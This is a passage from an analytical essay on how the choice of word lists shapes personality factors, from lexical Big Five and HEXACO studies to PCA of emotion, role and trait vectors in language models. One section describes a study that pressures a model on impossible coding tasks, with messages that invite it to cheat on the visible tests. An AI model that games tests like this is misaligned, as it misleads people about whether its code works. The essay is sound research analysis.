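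HEXACO also has a selection problem, because Ashton and colleagues included only studies that already seemed to show the six factors and left out those that used wider lists of words. Saucier therefore tested the model on eight studies with wide lists, two in English and one each in Chinese, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish. For each study, he took a seven-factor solution and checked which factors the marker words for the Big Five and for HEXACO's six factors loaded on.

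Across the eight studies, 40 Big Five factors could have appeared, but seven were missing, meaning that none of their markers were among the leading words. Intellect was missing most often, from four studies. Only three of the 48 possible factors from the six-factor model were missing. Of the Big Five markers that did appear, 25% were on the wrong factor, or 15% if a Big Five factor is allowed to split in two, compared with 14% for the six-factor model. The Big Seven had the highest share of missing factors, at 31% outside the study it came from.

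The six-factor model had an advantage in this test. Its markers were words that had recurred in at least three of Ashton and colleagues' studies, mostly in different languages, whereas the Big Five's markers came from Goldberg's research in English. Words chosen because they recur across languages should do better in new languages, whichever model is right. All three missing factors were honesty, which did not appear in the Spanish study or in either English study. When Saucier looked for the six factors that best summarised the wide lists, he found a version of Negative Valence in place of honesty. He regards the two sets as variants of one "Big Six", but the content of the sixth factor depends on whether the word list includes strongly evaluative words.

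### Other languages

When researchers translate an English questionnaire and give it to people elsewhere, the five factors often hold up reasonably well. But the translated items carry over the original choice of variables, which is the same problem as with Cattell's inherited list. A stronger test has to start again from each language's dictionary, as lexical studies do.

The first studies of this kind reproduced extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability fairly well, but not the fifth factor. In Dutch it was about being critical and rebellious, in Italian about being unconventional, and in Hungarian about integrity. In German, Czech and English it looked like intellect, which Saucier attributed in 1997 to researchers in those languages having included many more words for abilities and talents. Saucier and Goldberg later called the five factors the "Anglo-Germanic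 Big Five" because they appear more clearly in some languages than in others.

*Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) reports a less favourable result from six European studies. Conscientiousness replicated, but extraversion and agreeableness each often split in two, while emotional stability and intellect often failed to form coherent factors. The paper suggests that the splits might occur because the other factors are missing. If a language supports only three broad factors but the researcher asks for five, the analysis can produce the extra two by dividing the broad ones.

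In *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010) analysed data from 14 lexical studies in 12 languages. They extracted one to six factors from each study and compared all 91 pairs of studies, using the words each pair had in common. Before calculating the congruence coefficients, they rotated the factors in each pair to match as closely as possible, so that a difference in the position of the axes alone couldn't make a comparison fail. On average, only solutions with three or fewer factors were replicable.

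Comparing lexical studies across languages depends on translating and matching their words. In a 2008 comparison of 13 studies, De Raad's team could match only about 30% of the words in a typical pair of studies. Poor translations would lower the agreement between studies, but leaving out words with no counterpart could raise it, because those words may describe what is distinctive about a culture.

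Larger solutions can still be useful when they don't fully replicate. In the 2008 comparison, matching factors in six-factor solutions had an average congruence of about 0.75, the same value earlier research had found for five-factor solutions. Matching factors in Peabody and Goldberg's seven data sets also averaged about 0.75, although all the data came from American college students rated on the same 57 scales. Peabody and Goldberg didn't rotate the factors to match, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a congruence of 0.75 between two languages doesn't necessarily mean that their speakers see personality very differently.

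Some researchers think even three factors are too many. In a review of lexical studies in 16 languages, Saucier found that solutions with one or two factors were the easiest to replicate across languages and word lists. In *The Cross-Cultural Big Two*, Thalmayer, Mather and colleagues (2024) argue that a two-factor model replicates across cultures better than its current rivals. One factor is roughly about morality and self-control, and the other is about energy and influence.

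Researchers can't choose the number of factors by ease of replication alone, because the broadest factors replicate most easily. In Saucier's 1997 data, the one-factor solution was extremely stable. It ran from "positive", "confident" and "cheerful" to "insecure", "moody" and "selfish", which is little more than good versus bad. A researcher who cared only about replication could stop there and lose nearly everything else that people say about each other.

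### Maa and Supyire

Most of these languages have dictionaries, many speakers and a large written literature. In *Personality Structure in East and West Africa*, Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019) studied two languages from much smaller-scale societies: Maa, spoken by Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania, and Supyire-Senufo, spoken by a community of horticulturalists in Mali. Both samples of speakers were small.

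According to the University of Zurich, where Thalmayer now works, the two-factor solutions in Maa and Supyire matched the two broad factors found elsewhere. The two languages also had similar three-factor solutions, about virtue, well-being and power. From the fourth factor onwards, the content was specific to each culture. Five factors described the Maa data best and ten the Supyire data, but neither set resembled the Big Five or included anything like openness.

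The agreement on three factors only partly supports the usual large three. Virtue overlaps with agreeableness and power with extraversion, but well-being isn't an obvious match for conscientiousness. The small samples also make the later factors less reliable, so some of what looks specific to a culture could be noise.

The lack of an openness factor is harder to attribute to noise, because it concerns which words people have and use. Under the lexical hypothesis, it suggests that differences in openness matter less in those communities, or at least that people there have less need to talk about them. They may still differ in how curious they are.

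Researchers also can't always choose words by the same rules. Swahili has few typical trait adjectives, so *Personality in Swahili culture* combined dictionary terms with descriptions that Swahili speakers gave in their own words, for a pool of 3,732 terms. Using only adjectives would have excluded much of what those speakers say about personality.

Established questionnaires had fitted African data poorly, so Kura, Rentzsch and Thalmayer, in *Big Six Personality Traits in the Africa Long Life Study*, used the marker words from the lexical studies behind HEXACO with 1,746 18-year-olds in Kenya, Namibia and South Africa. This was a compromise between importing a questionnaire and building a new one. The links with outcomes such as health and religiosity were similar to those in North America and Europe for honesty, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, but not for extraversion and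 emotionality. This is evidence that some of the scales measure similar things in different places, but it can't show which factors these teenagers' own vocabulary would have produced.

### Which factors depend on the list

One reading of these results is that the five factors reflect the exclusion rules. Researchers decided that personality meant stable dispositions, removed most of the other words, and then found dimensions of disposition. With different rules, they might have settled on attractiveness or Negative Valence as a basic dimension. The extra factors may also be useful, since Saucier found in 2009 that markers of the six factors from wide word lists predicted important outcomes better than the Big Five did alone.

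The other reading is that the largest factors appear with most reasonable word lists and only the smaller ones depend on selection. The best evidence is that Saucier's wider lists added new factors without removing the old ones. Cutler and Condon found something similar when they replaced people's ratings with language models' estimates of how similar adjectives are. Their first three factors appeared whether they used 435 words, 1,710 or about 18,000, while neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. Their unrotated factors don't correspond one-to-one to extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but a similar number recurred across lists.

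The factors don't all survive the same changes to the word list. The second reading is closer to the truth for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the first is largely right about the number five.

| Factor | What it survives | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | New raters, fresh dictionary searches, wider lists, most languages | The words between it and agreeableness move its axis |
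| Agreeableness | The same changes | It grows when the data mix people the raters like with people they dislike, and it gains bad temper in the six-factor model |
| Conscientiousness | The same changes, and it held up best in six European studies | Having few words for it makes it smaller |
| Emotional stability | New raters and most trait lists in English | Its size depends on how many words for it are included, and it is often incoherent in other languages |
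| Intellect or openness | Most English lists that include ability words | Its meaning depends on which words for intelligence are included, and some languages lack it |
| Honesty | Narrow lists in several languages | It is often lost or replaced when evaluative words are admitted |
| Attractiveness and Negative Valence | Some wide lists | They can't appear if the rules exclude their words |

The qualification "reasonable" matters because a list made up only of words for social effects produces entirely different axes. But researchers who try to cover ordinary descriptions of character, and include plenty of words for dispositions, will probably find something close to the three large factors.

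Emotional stability is harder to judge. Only four of Peabody and Goldberg's 57 representative scales were about it, so the factor will tend to be small in any list that reflects the proportions of English trait adjectives. Researchers can make it larger by adding words for temporary states, such as "tense" and "upset", but Peabody and Goldberg point out that researchers who do this need a reason for choosing words other than representing the vocabulary of traits. A clinical psychologist, for example, may have an excellent reason to include more words about anxiety and depression, but the size of the factor will partly reflect that decision.

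## What happens when the list changes for a language model

Two 2026 studies of emotion vectors disagreed about whether a single principal component matches arousal well. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues) used 27 emotions and found no such component. Hollowell used 171 emotions and found one, but then showed that it usually disappears with a random list of 27.

### Arousal with 27 emotions and with 171

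Sun and colleagues started from 211,225 short texts with emotion labels, kept those with exactly one label, and recorded the activation at each text's last token. Each emotion's vector is the average activation for its texts minus the average for neutral texts. To name the components, they had each model rate the 27 emotions for valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how activated). In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.89, but no component correlated with the arousal ratings at more than 0.54. Hollowell's second component in Gemma correlated with arousal at 0.67.

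The two studies used different models, texts and ratings, so Hollowell tested several explanations on Gemma. Skipping the step that removes neutral components made little difference. Two other sets of human ratings gave correlations of 0.64 and 0.50, and the second component was still the best match for arousal. Hollowell then drew random sets of 27 emotions from the 171 and reran the PCA on each. In two-thirds of the draws, the second component was no longer the best match for arousal, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

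A short list can do this because Gemma's second component explains only slightly more variance than the third. If the emotions are roughly normally distributed along each component, drawing 27 at random typically changes the second component's share of the variance by about 3 percentage points, which is more than its lead over the third. The first component's share typically changes by about 5 points, but its lead is 13 points.

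The choice of words matters as well as the length of the list. The middle half of Hollowell's draws gave correlations between 0.19 and 0.65, so about a quarter of the short lists did nearly as well as the full one. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 comes from running PCA on all 171 emotions and then looking at the 45 that have ratings from 1977. Running PCA on those 45 alone moves arousal off the second component. A researcher could reasonably have analysed only the rated words, and would probably have reported that Gemma has no separate arousal component.

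Hollowell concludes that the size of the list explains the disagreement. The random draws show that a short list is enough to produce a result like Sun and colleagues', but not that it caused theirs. A direct test would require extracting vectors for all 171 emotions from Sun and colleagues' models.

Arousal can still be recovered from the activations when the second component no longer represents it. Sun and colleagues did this with ridge regression, which finds the weighted sum of several components that best matches a set of ratings, with a penalty on large weights. This sum correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.87 in Llama, and Hollowell reached 0.89 with a supervised fit in Gemma. These correlations are inflated because the weights were chosen to match the ratings. With ten components and 27 emotions, for example, ordinary regression would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6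 with random ratings, though the penalty in ridge regression would lower this.

Sun and colleagues also tested their axes on 44,728 single words with human ratings. Correlations with those ratings reached 0.71 for valence but never exceeded 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. That is plausible, but an arousal axis that had partly fitted noise in the 27 ratings would also do badly on new words.

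In Gemma, arousal best matches the first or third component up to layer 26. Even at layer 40, the second component has a correlation of only 0.73 with arousal, compared with 0.81 for the best combination of the second and third.

Valence was much more stable. Hollowell found that it stayed aligned with the first component when the number of emotions changed, and its correlation with human ratings averaged 0.735 between layers 27 and 34. The word list still accounts for the surplus of unpleasant emotions.

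### The same emotions with different stories and pictures

A long list doesn't guarantee a clear arousal component either. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used stories written by two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers used both sets of stories to extract vectors from each model. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, using the first component for valence and the second for arousal.

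| Model analysed | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Swapping the stories shifted the arousal correlation by 0.20 to 0.28, while swapping the model shifted it by only 0.04. Apertus had a clearer arousal component with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the difference can't be due to each model handling its own writing best. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they leave testing this to later work.

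The valence correlations look steady partly because the table shows each model's best layer. With Apertus's stories, Gemma's valence correlation falls almost to zero by layer 18 and recovers only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A researcher who had decided beforehand to use a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, as Hollowell did, would probably have found little sign of valence on the first component.

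Xing, Liu and colleagues extended this comparison to pictures in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026). They used six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and three models that accept both text and images. The material came from seven sources: stories by three different models, two collections of photographs of real faces, synthetic portraits, and synthetic scenes meant to evoke an emotion. This gave 21 sets of six vectors.

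To compare the sets, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same internal relationships. For each set, one subtracts the average vector and fills a table with the dot product of every pair, meaning the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If the tables are $K$ and $L$, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

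This is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale, even when the two sets of vectors point in unrelated directions, so it can compare models with different coordinates.

The median CKA was 0.99 for different models with the same source and 0.90 for different sources with the same model. With only six items, CKA is high even when the patterns of similarity are unrelated. If six vectors have length 1 and add up to zero, their similarities to one another must average −0.2. Suppose those similarities have a standard deviation of 0.3. Two sets with unrelated patterns would then still have a CKA of about 0.73, because each vector's dot product with itself is 1 in both sets. Xing and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which compares only the similarities between different emotions. Its medians were 0.95 for different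 models and 0.66 for different sources, a much larger gap.

Much of the strongest change comes from RAF-DB, a collection of faces. In the vectors from its photographs, disgust is closer to happiness and fear to anger, whereas with most of the other sources, disgust is closer to anger and fear to surprise. The first component matched human valence ratings fairly consistently, but the second component's match with arousal varied from source to source, among both the texts and the pictures. These correlations are based on only six emotions, so they are very imprecise. A correlation of 0.8 across six points has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.98.

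Xing and colleagues conclude that the source matters more than the architecture for these three models. Their results support this, but the comparison depends on how much the sources and the models varied. The sources ranged from written stories to photographs of faces, while the models were all of similar size. The gap might be smaller with a wider range of models and only written stories.

The vectors themselves depend even more on the material used to derive them. Within a single model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, or more than 70 degrees apart. A "fear vector" is therefore specific to the material it came from, even if its relationships to the other emotions are similar with other material.

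Hollowell tested whether the relationships among the 171 emotions also hold outside Claude's stories. In 723 documents from other sources, pairs of emotion vectors with a high cosine similarity also tended to have high projections on the same tokens. The two measures correlated at 0.907 across all 14,535 pairs. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because vectors that point in similar directions tend to have similar projections on any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two measures would agree perfectly, whatever the vectors represented. A better test, which Hollowell lists as future work, would extract new vectors from stories written by another model or by people.

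### Seven ways of asking a model to try again

A very short list can almost determine its own first component. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, such as summing any list of numbers without adding them up. After the model's first attempt, Usman sent a follow-up message in one of eight styles: calm, pressure, urgency, approval, shame, curiosity, encouragement or threat. For each style except calm, Usman subtracted the calm style's average activation from that style's and scaled the result to length 1.

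In a PCA of these seven vectors, the first component explained 59.5% of the variance. To interpret it, Usman labelled pressure, threat and shame as negative, and curiosity and encouragement as positive. The difference between the averages of these two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.951 with the first component. Usman calls the analysis exploratory and notes that the labels came after the fact.

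The similarity of 0.951 is less impressive than it would be for two independent directions, because both come from the same seven vectors. Even a contrast with random weights on the styles would typically have a similarity of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.595) with this component. Approval and urgency, the two styles without a label, are also nearly identical (similarity 0.957), so they give extra weight to whatever they share.

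The messages also differed in how far they encouraged honesty or cheating. The curious message called the task a "genuine impossibility", and the encouraging one said that honesty was the right move. The pressure message allowed a "narrow shortcut", the urgent one asked for something that worked on the visible tests, and the threatening one mentioned that nobody was checking the hidden tests. The first component could therefore reflect this difference. Separating it from valence would require a list that includes a friendly message that allows cheating and a harsh one that insists on honesty.

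### What the list of roles may have built in

Lu and colleagues used a much longer list of roles, and they interpret the first component as similarity to the Assistant. But the design of the list suggests that their choice of roles may have helped to produce this component. Only a rerun with different roles could show how large any effect is.

The list mixes fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, with office occupations, such as reviewers and consultants. The two kinds differ in vocabulary, tone, subject matter and whether they could exist, so when a list has many of both, this contrast will tend to account for a lot of the variance. The list probably matters even more for the second component in Qwen and Llama, because the swarm, the hive and the egregore are near one end, and a list of human occupations would have no characters like these.

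Many roles also have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play. Gemma had 448 vectors from at most 275 roles, so at least 173 roles had both. Each kind therefore makes up between 39% and 61% of the vectors. With that split, the difference between the two kinds adds at least 95% as much variance as it would with an even split. For Llama, which had 377 vectors, the figure is at least 79%.

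The two contrasts probably reinforce each other. For a later steering experiment, Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. They had noticed that models usually played these roles while still identifying themselves as AI. If models do this less often when playing ghosts and bards, occupations and partial role-play will both fall toward the same end of the first component.

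This also affects the best evidence for Lu and colleagues' interpretation, the default Assistant's position almost at one end of the first component. They left the default answers out of the PCA, so the Assistant could have fallen elsewhere on that component. But the PCA included more than a hundred averages of answers in which the model identified as an AI, and the default Assistant presumably resembles those.

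Double entries probably don't explain the whole component. Llama had far fewer vectors than Gemma or Qwen, yet the first components of all three models are very similar. The separate analysis of 240 traits, with one vector per trait, also produced a first component that Lu and colleagues associate with the Assistant. They also measured how similar each trait's vector was to the default Assistant's activation, which allows a more direct check. The table lists the five traits at the relevant end of the first component and the five most similar to the default Assistant.

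| Model | End of the first trait component | Most similar to the default Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious |
| Qwen 3 32B | calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |

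In Gemma, the same five traits appear in both columns. Llama's columns share three traits and Qwen's share none, although "methodical" and "meticulous" in Qwen's columns mean nearly the same thing. The trait analysis is therefore strong evidence that similarity to the Assistant is a major dimension in Gemma. It also makes this more likely for Llama, but it is weaker evidence for Qwen.

A few components are enough to summarise these vectors, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign of good coverage. But a few would also be enough for a narrow list of roles, and adding more roles of the same kind could reduce the number further, so we can't tell from the number of components what the list left out.

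A more convincing test would use one vector per role and draw the roles from a defined pool. Researchers could also rerun the PCA without the fantastical characters and with random subsets of the roles, as Hollowell did with emotions. If the default Assistant still fell at one end of the first component and far from the ends of the others, the result would be much less likely to come from the choice of roles.

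### Learning directions from bulk text

Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of concepts made in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that often has many thousands. It learns the dictionary from activations on a large body of text, which someone still has to choose, and researchers interpret the features afterwards.

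Training minimises the average error in rebuilding the activations, plus a penalty for using too many features at once. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of the tokens and has an average squared length of $m$ when active. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds about $pm$ to the average error. The formula for a word list also multiplies share by squared length. If a medical concept appears in 1 of every 100,000 tokens of web text but 1 of every 1,000 tokens of medical text, and $m$ is the same in both, leaving it out adds 100 times as much error with the medical text.

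*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an autoencoder with a fixed number of features will use them for the most common patterns in a broad dataset. In its experiments, autoencoders trained on medical text learned medical features that were more specific and easier to interpret than those of publicly available general autoencoders with the same capacity. An earlier report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found that training on chat data similarly helped autoencoders represent a chat model's direction for refusing requests.

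Common concepts can also take up more than one place in the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that a model represents as a circle, such as the days of the week. An autoencoder can keep lowering its error by covering the circle with more and more features, possibly leaving fewer for rarer concepts. The result resembles a word list with dozens of near-synonyms. The opposite problem arises when two concepts always occur together in the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training on reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

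Researchers can avoid choosing a dataset by having the model generate one. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) generated text from each model with no prompt except the marker that begins a sequence. They trained two autoencoders on the same text from different random starting points and counted the features that had a close match in both. In Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features matched with the model's own text, compared with 22% for two collections of instructions and 13% for a third.

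The advantage disappeared when Cho and colleagues compared the model's own text with ordinary web text. In four of five models, the model's own text gave the lowest share of matching features, though some of the differences were tiny. They suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models have learned. They measured how consistently one dataset produces the same features, so their results don't show whether different datasets produce the same ones. Unprompted text also over-represents whatever the model tends to write without instructions, so it isn't a neutral sample.

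The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting point as well as on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B but with different starting points, shared only 30% of their features. PCA doesn't have this problem, since the same vectors always give the same components. When autoencoders trained on different texts learn different features, researchers therefore need to know how much the features would have differed if the text had been the same.

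In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) separated the amount of data from the choice of data. They trained autoencoders on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token version rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed the activations almost as well. An autoencoder can therefore represent the activations well with features that another autoencoder wouldn't find.

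Ghosh and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing activations, keeping the amount of data the same. Random selection preserves how common each kind of activation is in the text. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds an activation far from those already chosen, so rare kinds get more weight. Random selection gave more accurate reconstruction, but a language model could describe the features from farthest-point sampling more successfully in 79% of comparisons. Cattell faced much the same choice when he decided whether to keep all 48 words around "talkative" or give each category one variable.

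They also prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the data grows. One condition is that each kind of activation has the same weight in both sets of data. Changing the text breaks this condition, so more data of the same kind can't be expected to remove the difference in features. The same distinction separates sampling error from a selection effect in a list of words. Accordingly, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, records the data as well as the model and layer when it classifies each study's claims.

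Bulk text still has advantages over a list of a few hundred words. It can contain concepts that no researcher would have thought to include, and others can train on a different collection and compare the results. Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to check axes that came from a list. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines features that make a model behave more like the Assistant when researchers steer with them. The features that produce the Assistant's characteristic traits were active in an average of 82% of samples when the model was the Assistant, and in 57% when it was playing another character. Every character had at least one of these features active almost all the time.

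This makes it harder to treat role-playing and being the Assistant as opposites. PCA on role vectors subtracts their average, which removes any Assistant traits that all the roles share. The first component can then show which roles are more like the Assistant than others, but not how much of the Assistant's character the model keeps when it plays the bard.

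## Whether the correlations describe behaviour or the meanings of words

Ratings of "kind" and "generous" may rise and fall together because kind people tend to be generous, or because the words mean similar things, so that anyone who calls a person kind will call them generous too. Both explanations predict the same correlation and therefore the same factors. Similarly, two trait vectors in a language model may be close because the model tends to show both traits together, or only because people write about the two traits in similar ways.

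### What the correlations run across

Every correlation is calculated across a set of cases, called the units of observation. For the Big Five, the cases are people. Studies of language models use several other kinds of case, which changes what a correlation means.

| Data | What is correlated | Unit of observation | Meaning of a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of people | Adjectives | People | People with high ratings on one adjective tend to have high ratings on the other |
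| Ratings of fictional characters | Trait scales | Characters | The same, for characters |
| Role vectors | Activation coordinates | Roles | Roles with a high number in one coordinate tend to have a high number in the other |
| Trait vectors | Traits | Activation coordinates | The two traits shift the activations in similar directions |
| Questionnaire answers | Items | Conversations | The two answers tend to occur after the same conversations |

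One alternative design, used in *Personality in weight space*, starts from correlations among 134 trained adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights.

Lu and colleagues ran the same PCA on their roles and their 240 traits, but the two lists correspond to different parts of a psychologist's data. Roles such as the bard and the analyst correspond to the people, since each is a character who can be more or less calm, while traits such as "calm" and "methodical" correspond to the adjectives. In the trait analysis, only the activation coordinates are left to take the place of people, and a coordinate isn't an example of anyone being calm. This difference isn't visible in the calculation because, apart from how it subtracts averages, PCA finds the same shares of variance whether the rows or the columns of a table are the cases.

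A correlation across the coordinates of two vectors in effect measures the angle between them. Geng and colleagues got the same result to four decimal places when they used cosine similarity instead. A correlation of 0.5 between two trait vectors therefore means that they are about 60 degrees apart. It doesn't necessarily mean that a model which shows one trait will usually show the other.

The four-role example from earlier shows how far the two kinds of correlation can differ. Take two concept vectors at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The roles' projections onto them are simply the two columns of numbers, which had variances of 5 and a covariance of 3. Across the four roles, the two concepts therefore correlate at 3/5 = 0.6. In general, if $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations across the cases, the projections onto $v$ and $w$ have the correlation

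$$r = \frac{v^{\mathsf T} S\, w}{\sqrt{(v^{\mathsf T} S\, v)(w^{\mathsf T} S\, w)}}$$

The angle depends only on the two vectors, but $S$ depends on the cases, so the same two concepts could be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated across a different set of roles or conversations.

### Ratings of near-strangers

Psychologists began to worry about this soon after Norman's 1963 study, in which students rated peers they knew well. In 1966 Passini and Norman repeated it with students who had spent less than 15 minutes in the same room and hadn't had a chance to talk. The ratings gave much the same five factors.

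Nobody can tell in a few silent minutes whether a stranger is responsible, so most of the correlations must have come from the students' own ideas about which traits go together. A student who guessed from someone's clothes that he was tidy presumably guessed that he was responsible too. These ideas may have been right, since the students could have learned from people they did know that tidy people tend to be responsible. Even so, the five factors can appear in ratings that contain almost no information about the people rated.

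Two anthropologists, Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade, argued that the same thing happens when raters know people well. They compared three tables of correlations or similarities, all for the same categories of behaviour:

1. Observers record behaviour as it happens, which shows how often the categories occur in the same people.
2. The observers later rate the same people from memory.
3. Judges say how similar the categories are in meaning.

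*Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) summarises the seven studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed. Ratings from memory had an average correlation of 0.75 with the similarities in meaning. Records of behaviour correlated only 0.26 with the similarities in meaning and about 0.25 with the ratings. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that people who can't remember exactly what happened fill in the gaps with what the words mean, which they called systematic distortion. They accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that the differences are organised into traits.

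One of the data sets came from a summer camp, where Theodore Newcomb's observers recorded the behaviour of 30 boys and later rated them. Romer and Revelle reprint the correlations among five kinds of behaviour related to extraversion, which average 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings. The correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was 0.08 in the records but 0.92 in the ratings. If the records are right, the five kinds of behaviour were only weakly related, and the observers greatly overestimated how far they formed an extraverted type.

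### Agreement between raters

McCrae and Costa say that one of the strongest arguments for the model is that the five factors appear in both self-reports and ratings by others. This agreement is a weak reply to Shweder and D'Andrade, because people describe themselves and their friends in the same language. Both kinds of rating would produce the five factors even if the factors came entirely from the meanings of words.

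Agreement about particular people is better evidence. The Air Force officer candidates whom Tupes and Christal studied agreed to some extent about which of their comrades were talkative. If a single rater's reliability is 0.25, the middle of Tupes and Christal's range, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of about 0.87. Raters can't agree on which men are talkative just by knowing what the word means. Shared stereotypes about appearance could explain part of the agreement, but this is less plausible for men who had lived and trained together for months.

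Ratings like these contain information about people, but the correlations between different adjectives might not. Two raters can correctly agree that a man is kind and then both infer, without any evidence, that he is generous. To rule this out, researchers need records of behaviour that don't depend on such inferences.

### How observers record behaviour

Shweder and D'Andrade thought they had such records, but in 1979 Jack Block and two colleagues objected that counting how often a behaviour occurs isn't enough to measure a complex psychological concept. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but called this irrelevant, because they needed a simple and direct measure to find out whether memory distorts.

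Romer and Revelle object more specifically that the observers usually assigned each act to the one category that fitted best and gave every other category a zero. If eight people each show a different one of eight behaviours and an observer records them this way, every pair of categories has a correlation of −1/7, or about −0.14, even pairs as similar as "dominant" and "extraverted". Someone recorded as dominant gets a zero for extraverted, so the method can't show that the two go together. Later ratings don't have this problem, because the observer rates each person on every category.

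To test this, Romer and Revelle wrote 32 short descriptions of eight imaginary people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Each person consistently showed one of eight traits. Four graduate students chose the best category for each description, while four others rated each description on all eight categories. All eight students then rated the imaginary people from memory. Romer and Revelle calculated the correlations between traits for each student at both stages and compared them with a theoretical pattern based on the traits' meanings.

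| What they compared | One category per description | Ratings on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| First records and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| First records and meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory and meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The students who chose one category reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern, in that their memories matched the meanings of the words more closely than their first records did. The pattern disappeared when students gave full ratings from the start. Romer and Revelle conclude that the meanings of words affect how people first interpret behaviour, and that memory then preserves that interpretation.

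This seriously weakens the case for distortion in memory, even though only eight students took part. It doesn't show that real behaviour is organised into traits, because Romer and Revelle built the traits into their imaginary people and used trait adjectives to describe them. One student's results support part of the opposing view. The student's ratings from memory correlated at only 0.11 with their first ratings, so they had forgotten nearly everything about which person had which traits. Yet the correlations between traits in the two sets of ratings matched at 0.92. The structure stayed almost the same without accurate knowledge of the individuals, much as it did in Passini and Norman's ratings of strangers.

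Romer and Revelle don't think the influence of meaning is a fault. They compare raters to scientists who measure the sides of many rectangles. Length and width are independent concepts, so if the rectangles varied enough, the scientists would expect the two measurements to be uncorrelated and would suspect their instruments if they weren't. The comparison doesn't quite work, because longer doors and books also tend to be wider, although "long" doesn't mean "wide". The meanings of two words don't determine how the qualities they name are related in a particular population, which is what a psychologist wants to know.

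### 385 traits in fictional characters and in Qwen

A trait vector comes from text that a model writes when told to be, for example, calm. This is like asking an actor to play a calm person and then a methodical one. If the two performances are similar, we learn how the actor imagines the traits, but not whether calm people are methodical.

Geng and colleagues compared the correlations between personality traits in people's ratings with those in one language model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The ratings came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated the correlation across 2,000 characters in the human data and the correlation between the two trait vectors across 3,584 activation coordinates in the model. The two sets of correlations matched at 0.765, or 0.708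 without pairs of near-synonyms.

The match was best for traits with obvious effects on behaviour, such as empath to psychopath, and worst for scales that hardly apply to most characters, such as Coke to Pepsi. Removing the model's largest component from every vector still left a correlation of 0.61, so the match didn't depend only on that component.

However, the human ratings also influenced the model's side of the comparison. To get a vector for cunning, Geng and colleagues told the model to be a character known for being cunning, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. They chose the five characters with the highest human ratings at each end of each scale. The 385 scales required 3,850 choices but used only 877 different characters, so the average character appeared more than four times. Scales that people rate similarly will tend to share characters, which could make their vectors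 similar even if the model itself didn't represent the traits as related.

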